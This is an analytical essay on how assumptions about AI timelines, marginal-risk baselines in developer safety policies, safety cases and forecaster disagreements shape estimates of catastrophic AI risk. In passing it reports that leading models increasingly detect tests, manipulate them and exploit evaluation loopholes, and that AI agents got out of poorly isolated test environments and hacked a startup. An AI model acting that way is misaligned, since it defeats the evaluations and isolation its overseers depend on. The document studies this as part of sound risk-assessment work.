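The premise that AI won't improve in sudden jumps is riskier to assume. DeepMind relies on it to test safety measures on weaker systems before stronger ones exist, so if it is false, the danger is greater than the plan allows for. METR's finding doesn't refute the premise, because an AI that speeds up research can produce very fast progress in calendar time without any sudden jump relative to the inputs.

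Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne avoid most of the dispute by asking whether humanity will survive over thousands of years. Powerful AI would arrive within that period whether it came in 2030 or 2080. A premise such as "powerful AI will arrive at some point" can therefore meet a threshold that "powerful AI will arrive before 2035" does not. But they still count the possibility that powerful AI never arrives as one way humanity could survive.

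Analysts can legitimately make a premise more likely by lengthening the horizon, but this changes what the estimate can be used for. A minister deciding whether to fund a safety institute for the next five years would learn little from a risk estimate that covers the next three thousand. The date advanced AI arrives may still matter, because it determines how long people have to prepare.

### How the date changes the risk

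An early arrival can raise an estimate in two ways. It leaves more years before the horizon in which something can go wrong, and it leaves researchers fewer years to prepare. If the risk in each year after arrival is $r$ and there are $n$ such years before the horizon, the total risk is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

The table applies this to three arrival dates, with a horizon at the start of 2070. The figures are invented, and they assume a lower yearly risk for later dates because researchers would have had longer to work on safety.

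| Powerful AI arrives at the start of | Probability | Years of exposure | Yearly risk | Total risk before 2070 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 40 | 0.5% | 18.2% | 5.45% |
| 2045 | 40% | 25 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 1.95% |
| 2060 | 30% | 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.30% |
| All dates | 100% | | | | 7.70% |

In this example, arrival in 2030 is about 18 times as dangerous as arrival in 2060. If safety work made no difference and the yearly risk were always 0.2%, the total risks would be 7.7% and 2.0%, a ratio of about four. Most of the gap therefore comes from safety work, and an analyst who models only the years of exposure will understate how much timelines matter.

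Fixing the date at 2045 gives a risk of 4.9%, over a third below the weighted figure, even though 2045 is both the median and the most likely of the three dates. The weighted figure is higher because the early date adds far more risk than the late date removes.

In this example, a very long horizon makes the arrival date almost irrelevant if the danger never fades. If the yearly risks stay the same for 3,000 years after arrival, the total is nearly 100% for arrival in 2030 and about 95% for arrival in 2060. If instead all the danger falls in the first ten years after arrival, the totals for the three arrival dates are 4.9%, 2.0% and 1.0% however long the horizon is, and arrival in 2030 is still about five times as dangerous as arrival in 2060. A long horizon therefore removes the difference in exposure but not the difference in preparation, and an analyst who uses one needs some reason to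 think that the difference in preparation is small.

### What if safety research wins the race?

In the table, more time for safety work lowers the yearly risk. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, modelled the same effect by allowing either alignment or catastrophe to come first. Bates also included other disasters, such as nuclear war, that would kill everyone before AI could. Carlsmith's model has six steps to catastrophe but leaves out events that could happen first and prevent it.

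Bates got the dates by surveying people interested in AI risk. Their median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. Bates drew dates at random from the answers, thousands of times, so alignment sometimes came first, and the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. An analyst who fixed both dates at their medians would conclude that alignment always comes three to six years after the catastrophe.

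That is a fall of 3.1 percentage points, or 32% of the original risk, so "about a third" is fair. In the write-up, Bates describes the change once as an increase of about 30% and elsewhere as a shift of nearly half of the probability. Neither description fits the figures. Part of the probability shifted to nuclear war and other disasters that happened first, so the fall isn't all good news.

A fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is plausible. If something else happens first in a fraction $w$ of the runs that would have ended in an AI catastrophe, the new risk is $9.8\% \times (1 - w)$, which equals 6.7% when $w$ is about 32%. About 20% of the respondents put alignment clearly before catastrophe. Other disasters and combining different people's answers could account for the rest of $w$.

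That mixing is also the weakest part of the model. Bates could pair one respondent's date for catastrophe with another's date for alignment, as if the dates were independent. They are probably correlated, because faster AI research may bring catastrophe sooner but may also let AI help researchers solve alignment sooner. If alignment always came four years after the date of catastrophe, it would never come first, and the whole reduction from alignment would disappear. If the dates were related differently, alignment might come first more often than in Bates's model.

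Bates also treats alignment as a single event that cuts the risk from out-of-control AI to zero, and admits that this definition may have been too strict. Partial progress is more likely, but it does not affect the outcome of the race.

An analyst can use the model to estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Bates estimates, without much confidence, that each year of delay raises the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 46 years that adds up to 4.6 points, which is consistent with roughly halving a risk of about 10%. The benefit depends on safety research continuing throughout the delay.

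### When the average hides two kinds of world

Bates's other essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, looks at uncertainty in the six probabilities themselves. It asked 42 people for estimates of steps like Carlsmith's, this time given that somebody invents AGI. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. (This is higher than the 9.8% in the race model, so the two results can't simply be combined.)

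Bates then simulated 5,000 worlds, picking one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random for each world and multiplying the answers. About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Many of the risks were low because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change the result.

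The essay's headline figure is a risk of 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the simulated risks. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Bates presents 1.6% as the survey respondents' best estimate once their uncertainty is taken into account. If that estimate is supposed to be an overall probability, it should be the ordinary average instead. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, with risks of 20% and 0.2%. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is the ordinary average, 10.1%. The geometric mean is 2%, about a fifth of that.

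The same holds for the 5,000 worlds. Because the answers to the six questions were drawn independently, the ordinary average of the products should be close to the product of the averages, 18.7%. The simulation shows how unevenly the risk may be spread, but it doesn't lower the overall estimate.

The method is also brittle when the steps are correlated, as Bates says. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 10%. The average product is 25% if the two probabilities are independent, but 41% if they are always both high or both low. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may well also think that a misaligned AI would be hard to contain. Mixing that person's answers with an optimist's loses this correlation and creates many scenarios that nobody in the survey believed in.

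Still, the split matters for policy. A government told that the risk is 18.7% might choose moderate rules, which could be needlessly expensive if the risk is really 1% and useless if it is 60%. Bates recommends spending more on finding out which kind of world this is, and preparing a strategy for each. This makes most sense for questions that research could settle, such as how well people can contain a misbehaving AI. But the disagreements among 42 people may not show which worlds are possible.

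Timelines can produce the same kind of split. The 7.7% in the earlier table is an average of the risks for three arrival dates, which are 18.2%, 4.9% and 1.0%, and none of these is near 7.7%. An analyst who reports only the average leaves out the calculation's most useful result, that the risk estimate will change a lot once people know when powerful AI is coming.

Even forecasts of the arrival date depend on how analysts handle such averages. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* notes that setting every model parameter to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of the full simulations.

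### Planning for early arrival without expecting it

A safety team can weigh different AI timelines in its risk estimate and still spend most of its time on the case where advanced AI arrives early. The estimate depends on how likely and how dangerous each case is, but the choice of work also depends on how much the team can do about each one.

Suppose the team uses the three arrival dates from the table and has to choose between two projects. One develops safeguards that a company could install within months. It would cut the risk by 4 percentage points if powerful AI arrives in 2030 and do nothing otherwise, because by 2045 other people would have built something better. The other is slow basic research. It would be too late for 2030 but would cut the risk by 1 point for arrival in 2045 and half a point for 2060. The expected benefits are

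$$0.30 \times 4 = 1.2 \text{ points for the safeguards}$$

$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.55 \text{ points for the research}$$

The team should build the safeguards, even though early arrival is unlikely by its own estimates. Building them remains the better choice as long as the chance of early arrival is above about 16%, assuming the relative probabilities of the other two dates stay the same.

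There is a good practical argument for expecting numbers like these. Work to prepare for an early arrival of AI, such as building safeguards, can't wait, whereas much of the work for a late arrival can be done later, by more people who know more about what the systems look like. If AI hasn't arrived by 2035, today's researchers can turn to the longer problems then.

The argument fails if little can be done in a short time. If the quick safeguards cut the early risk by only 1 point, their expected benefit is 0.3 points and the slow research is better. So people who agree about timelines can still disagree about what to work on, because they disagree about what a few years of effort can achieve. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. He concludes that people need more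 time, which would favour efforts to slow AI down over either project.

Zvi also separates his forecast from his advice. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Yet he thinks a plan that needs time beyond 2027 is bad, and so is one that depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. The quick safeguards would be ready in time, but a team that dismissed all its basic researchers to build them would have no fallback if AI progress took longer.

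The team would make worse choices if it actually believed in early arrival. With the chance of early arrival at 100%, the slow research has no value, so even a tiny grant for it would look like a waste, whereas the same grant can be a bargain if the chance is 30%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, warned in a 2022 essay about a related habit. People assume that some improbable thing is true because their work can succeed only if it is. In his view, they have stopped reasoning about the real world. For example, a team that thinks alignment will probably be hard might assume it will be easy because its methods are useless otherwise, and then stop looking for methods that would work if alignment is hard.

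Relying on several uncertain assumptions is worse than relying on one, because their probabilities multiply. If a team assumes that advanced AI will arrive early, that the government will be willing to act and that rival companies will cooperate, and each assumption is independent and 30% likely, the team is planning for a scenario with a 2.7% chance of happening.

Early arrival is a frightening assumption and hardly an improbable one on the newest forecasts, so it isn't quite what Yudkowsky had in mind, but it can still be convenient. A team that assumes it has only two years left has an excuse to skip any research that would take five, including research it would rather not do. The benefit calculation guards against this as long as the team keeps using 30% in it and honestly estimates what the five-year research would achieve.

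## What do AI developers hold fixed when they report a model's risk?

A company about to release a model already knows when that model will arrive, so it can leave aside most of the debate about AI timelines. It usually asks how much the model will add to existing risk. This means comparing a world with the model to a world without it, which requires assumptions about what the world without it contains.

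### The risk that one model adds

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a new AI model adds to a chosen baseline. If $W$ is the baseline, then

$$\text{marginal risk} = P(H \mid W \text{ plus the new model}) - P(H \mid W)$$

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), contrasts marginal risk with absolute, or total, risk. The brief says marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and offer little evidence about the total. For example, a tester can compare how far novices get using a model with how far they get using a search engine, without knowing how many would-be terrorists there are.

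The baseline can be human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 study, sorts baselines into two types. A *pre-AI* baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

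The choice of baseline can change the estimate of the risk a model adds tenfold. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how much a model would help them. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed without AI, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The yearly damage is $10 million. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $30 million, so the model adds $20 million. But if rival models have already raised the rate to 2.8%, the damage is already $28 million, and the new model adds only $2 million.

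A likelihood threshold doesn't help developers choose between the pre-AI and post-AI baselines. The pre-AI baseline describes the world of 2023, so it is certainly false of the present. It is still a legitimate comparison, as is the post-AI baseline, which is true on the day of release. Like a limit of scope, the baseline determines what the figure measures, so readers can't interpret the figure without knowing the baseline.

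A baseline that seems fixed can change over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers ask whether AI models create risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies, such as search engines. Search engines now produce AI-written answers, so anyone who uses "internet search" as a baseline needs to specify the year.

### Four models that each add one point

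Suppose a company can release a model only if it adds no more than two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that the risk without modern AI is 1%, and that four successive models each add one point.

| Latest model released | Total risk | Added since the previous model | Added since before modern AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | | |
| First | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
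| Third | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth | 5% | 1 point | 4 points |

Every model passes when it is compared with the one before it, even though the models have together added four points. The third and fourth fail if the baseline is the world before modern AI.

The company could release a fifth model, or a twentieth, without breaking the first version of the rule. If it had a model that added three points, it could release a weaker version first and the full one later, and both would pass. Likewise, if an AI safety reviewer split one risk into ten small ones, each would pass. If four companies released the four models, each company's report would show a single point.

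*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look safe on its own while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the cumulative risk by the time it becomes too high.

The four-point figure can mislead too. When the company decides whether to release the fourth model, the first three are already in use, so holding back the fourth would avoid only one point of risk. If the company weighed the fourth model's benefits against all four points, it would be counting the earlier models' risk against the new one. But a legislator who wants to know whether AI has become too dangerous needs the 5% total, because she may be able to act on all four models. A report that gave both the one-point increase and the 5% total would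 be useful to both the company and the legislator.

### What the companies' policies allow

In 2025, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI developers were inconsistent about specifying their baseline. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and that at least six of these (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors.

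Some developers referred to other models only indirectly. Amazon asked whether a model gives people material help beyond existing tools, which might include other models. Microsoft explicitly mentioned freely downloadable models. OpenAI's clause, the most detailed, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones, but only if OpenAI had rigorously confirmed the facts and judged that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas previously it had ruled out anything above medium risk.

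Meta's test has a logical flaw. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a specified catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models and a terrorist could use either. Removing either model alone would not prevent the attack, so neither reaches the threshold, even though removing both would prevent it. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

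Anthropic has since changed its policy the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. The new text describes the previous policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That slightly overstates the change, because the May 2025 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

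The 2026 policy uses both kinds of baseline. One capability threshold depends on whether a model could replace the rare experts whom a weapons team would otherwise need, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That is close to a pre-AI baseline. But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, it may also cite the risks of other companies' models as an argument. If it does so while the industry-wide risk is high, its published Risk Report has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models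 pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution is small. A reader of such a report should therefore find the information in both columns of the four-model table, at least in words.

OpenAI's position is less settled. In May 2026 it still described its Preparedness Framework, which contains the marginal-risk clause, as the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

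In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it might adjust its recommended security levels if a model could do little more than public models with weaker security. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a year later Google raised the level to "2+" for three types of dangerous capability and began tracking some capabilities before they reach its red lines. The higher starting level doesn't by itself prevent Google from lowering it later.

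### Should a rival's model count as background?

If a terrorist can already download a model that helps him as much as a new one would, strict safeguards on the new model will hardly slow him down. Safeguards also take money and time, and a company that adopts them alone may lose customers to its competitors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. It considers the added risk minimal if a release only offers what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and it would reserve the most intensive testing for releases that surpass the best closed models. It acknowledges that comparing models on release day doesn't establish how much harm may follow.

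Anthropic argues more broadly that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In July 2026 Anthropic said that this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Both arguments treat other companies' behaviour as given. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". That those risks are unavoidable is a substantial assumption. It is nearly true of open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It is much less secure for a closed model, because its owner could strengthen the safeguards next week, or a government could require it to. If two companies each treat the other's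 risk as unavoidable, both may weaken their safeguards, even though each is right about the other only because the other reasons in the same way.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may treat theft and safety risks differently. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect them against theft. That makes sense, since a thief gains little from stealing a model if he could download a similar one. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety risks.

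A company also has to know that its rival's model really is as capable and less protected. Developers struggle to measure even their own models, and rivals keep some safeguards secret. Suppose a company is 80% sure that a rival's model is equally dangerous and poorly protected. If that is right, relaxing its own safeguards adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, and if it is wrong, 3 points. Weighing the premise gives

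$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 0.68 \text{ points}$$

which is nearly seven times the figure the company would report if it took the premise for granted. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation works like a likelihood threshold here, though the framework names no number.

Even when the premise is true, the added risk depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say that relaxing safeguards would add no risk if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Harm from accidents grows with the number of users. If a rival's chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000 and has a million users, it harms 10 people. A company with five million users that lowers its safeguards to match will harm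 another 50, whom the rival's chatbot would not have harmed just by existing. For loss of control, two models that each carry an independent 1% chance of disaster carry about a 2% chance between them, not counting the possibility that they act together.

Other industries also use relative standards. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which sets the standard by good current practice. A clause about competitors' weaker safeguards instead ties the standard to the least careful company. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is an improvement, but it would allow a standard only slightly above the rival's.

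### Users, safeguards, security and tests

A developer also assumes a good deal about its own model and the people who will use it. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each must describe the threats considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk. These reports depend on several premises already in the policy that governs them.

| Subject | Premise | Reason in the policy | Kind of support |
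|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Teams that try to invent new chemical or biological weapons will have resources on the scale of millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities | Such teams are realistic | Likelihood, without a figure |
| Safeguards | Protections against weapons misuse will keep working as attackers adapt | Continual attempts to break them | Likelihood, without a figure |
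| Security | Sophisticated insiders who might steal a model add little to the risk | Few employees could do it, and other routes to misuse are likelier | Likelihood and effect on the result, without figures |
| Tests | Results in testing show how a model will behave in use | None, and the policy warns that models may increasingly detect and manipulate tests | Neither |
| Rivals | Other developers' risks are unavoidable | The company decides alone in a competitive industry | Context |

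Anthropic states the premise about safeguards as an expectation and says it can't offer guarantees. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of finding *jailbreaks* (ways to get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. It had compared its automated system with bounties run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. This is good evidence about how thoroughly Anthropic searches, but weaker evidence that the filters will hold, because the comparison leaves out any jailbreaks that both the system and the participants missed.

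The security premise dates from May 2025, when Anthropic dropped the requirement that its standard protections stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The weapons threat it was considering involves many people using an unguarded model, and it thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that the few employees capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk. Anthropic was right to consider both how likely the premise is to fail and how much a failure would matter. But theft could still be fairly likely even if a jailbreak is more likely, and a single thief could give everyone unguarded access by posting the model online.

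The policy no longer treats the risk from insiders as negligible once AI can automate AI research. At that point, its recommendations for the industry require a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, explicitly including the chief executive, couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. This fits Price's view that a possibility should be harder to ignore when the stakes are higher, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally.

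Most developers probably leave some kinds of user out of their risk estimates without deciding to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. An unlisted misuse gets no weight in the estimate, as if the developer had assumed it would never happen.

The premise about tests is the most doubtful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In 2026, developers also found that some test environments were less isolated than they had assumed. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI concluded its existing safety assumptions weren't strong enough.

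OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a policy of depending less on any one premise. During training, when OpenAI can't yet fully rely on a model's good behaviour, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on good behaviour and other controls. Three protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but the figure could be as high as 10% if one weakness defeats all three. The company has then replaced three premises about individual protections with one about how their failures are related.

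### Assumptions in a safety case

OpenAI's post also announces that the company now uses *safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It divides one main claim into narrower claims until each rests on evidence or on a stated assumption. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use an example whose main claim is that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it. The first is that, even without safeguards, the system wouldn't give attackers who use conventional methods any extra help in a realistic setting. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

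A claim that a model gives "extra help" depends on a baseline, which could be the world before AI or the world with AI already in it. A single line of a safety case can assume either one without saying which, so a careful developer would write the baseline next to the claim.

A *defeater* is a doubt that could undermine part of the argument. Suppose the evidence for the first claim is that the model failed a set of hacking tasks. The developer has assumed that its testers got the model to perform as well as it can, and a defeater would be that a criminal group with better software could get it to perform better. The developer can run the tests again with better software, change the model, narrow the claim, or record the doubt as a risk it accepts. In each case, a reader can see what the developer assumed and how it responded to the doubt.

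Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to search for defeaters with the explicit goal of finding flaws. The developer then prioritizes these doubts by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to put a number on confidence in a small fragment of the cyber case with seven components. To be 95% confident in the claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every component. If the components are independent,

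$$0.993^7 \approx 95.2\%$$

A second method adds up the doubts about each component. Seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%, which leaves 95.1% confidence. This method is safer because overall confidence can't be lower than the result, however the doubts are related. If confidence in each component were only 95%, the first method would give about 70% and the second 65%. A full safety case has many more than seven components, and Barrett and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as the argument grows. It might get easier if several different arguments supported the same claim, so that one could fail without undermining the others.

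Somebody also has to supply the seven numbers. Barrett and colleagues used language models to simulate a panel of experts, which is easier to repeat and inspect than a panel of people. But repeatable estimates can still be inaccurate, and models trained on similar material may omit the same defeaters.

Unlike carmakers and writers of aircraft software, AI developers have no standards that define how much assurance a given level of risk requires, so each has to decide for itself whether 95% confidence is enough. A developer that is 95% confident in an argument that the risk is 0.1% still hasn't accounted for the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Most of the risk may lie in that 5%, as with the premise that safeguards will hold.

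## Can one number be given when the premises are disputed?

A safety case concerns one model and one kind of harm. Forecasters who estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have to take a position on far more premises, and their figures can differ more than a hundredfold.

### What divides the forecasters

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity's survival. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to tell from zero on the published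 graph. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

The Institute then brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, identified some of the questions that separated the two sides and some longer-run harms that both expected. The main finding, according to Molly Hickman, who used to work at the Institute, was that much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview (*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, 2024).

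Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement about AI in what guests had said on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. They had language models break each argument into its premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these pairs as contradictory and searched those for *root* disagreements, meaning ones that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled some other point.

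Speakers make more claims of some kinds than of others, so Koçak and colleagues compared each kind's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises:

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, and definitions make up the rest. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. An analyst's risk estimate will be low if it assumes LeCun's answers to those questions and high if it assumes Yampolskiy's.

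A listener often can't tell which premises a speaker is taking for granted. In the whole collection, 76% of the conclusions rested on an argument with at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated.

This evidence comes from one podcast's guests and the reasons they gave in public. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they checked the premises, not which disagreements the models had classified as roots. Speakers also left values unstated more often than anything else, so the models may have missed some conflicts about values. Koçak and colleagues reply that the adversarial collaboration, which gave participants months to bring up unstated values, also traced the dispute mainly to causal models and forecasts. Agreement between two such different methods makes the finding more credible.

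### Four ways to survive

An analyst can try to put all the disputed premises into one calculation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, do this by asking how humanity might survive over the next few thousand years. They describe four ways:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
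- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any of the four succeeds, so the probability of destruction is the probability that they all fail:

$$P(\text{destruction}) = f_1 \times f_2 \times f_3 \times f_4$$

Here $f_1$ is the chance of no technical plateau, and each later $f$ is the chance that the next story fails if all the earlier ones have. If each $f$ is 50%, the result is $0.5^4$, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues also calculate the result for several imaginary forecasters. The middle columns show the chance that each story succeeds if the ones before it fail.

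| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times lower than the pessimist's. Cappelen and colleagues say that the optimist's chance of *survival* is 6,561 times higher, but it is only about three times higher (99.99% against 34%). They also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5–25% chance of success, and report a risk between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be $0.75^4$, or about 32%.

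"AI Survival Stories" rejects the strong optimist's figures because it finds serious difficulties with every story of how humanity survives. A ban, for example, would need the whole world's agreement, although each country would gain by breaking it. The paper concludes that the risk is at least 5%, and argues that anyone who disagrees has to be very confident about something. Suppose a forecaster gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so to keep the total risk under 5% she also has to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of saving humanity.

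Some premises that forecasters often take for granted are left uncertain in the model, including the premise that AI will become extremely powerful. Others are built into its definitions. "Destruction" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population, and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI systems merely taking political control. The definition also leaves out futures in which people survive in lasting misery, as Vredenburgh (2025) points out in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a commentary mainly about precaution.

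### What if there is a fifth way?

Adding a fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's risk, from 6.25% to 3.125%. So the result depends on the premise that the list of stories is complete.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of them hostile to human goals and beyond human control. Humanity might survive there because any system that tried to take over would face resistance from the others. He compares this to the present, when no single person can destroy humanity and large groups that might want to would struggle to coordinate.

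Cappelen and colleagues could add a catch-all story called "anything else", but Dung doesn't think that would help, because a forecaster's estimate can't reflect a scenario she has never thought of, even if a label on her list covers it. He therefore treats the survival-story figure as an upper bound on the risk. Traditional arguments that list ways AI could cause a catastrophe may also omit some, so he treats their results as lower bounds. He suggests using both kinds of argument together. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

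Carlsmith's original 5.1% is roughly a lower bound of this kind, though his definition of catastrophe differs a little. Anyone who accepts it can't also accept the strong optimist's upper bound of 0.01%. Combining Carlsmith's figure with the moderate optimist's 6.25% gives a range of 5.1% to 6.25%. That range is narrow, but its ends are only as reliable as the ten guesses behind them. A forecaster who is too pessimistic about alignment can have an "upper bound" that is too low or a "lower bound" that is too high.

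Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's world of many AIs as a fifth story and agree in principle that their figure is an upper bound, but they still think it is informative. They compare it to estimating the chance that a friend comes to your party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or trouble with the babysitter. There could be a reason you haven't thought of, but it would be odd if that were what kept him away.

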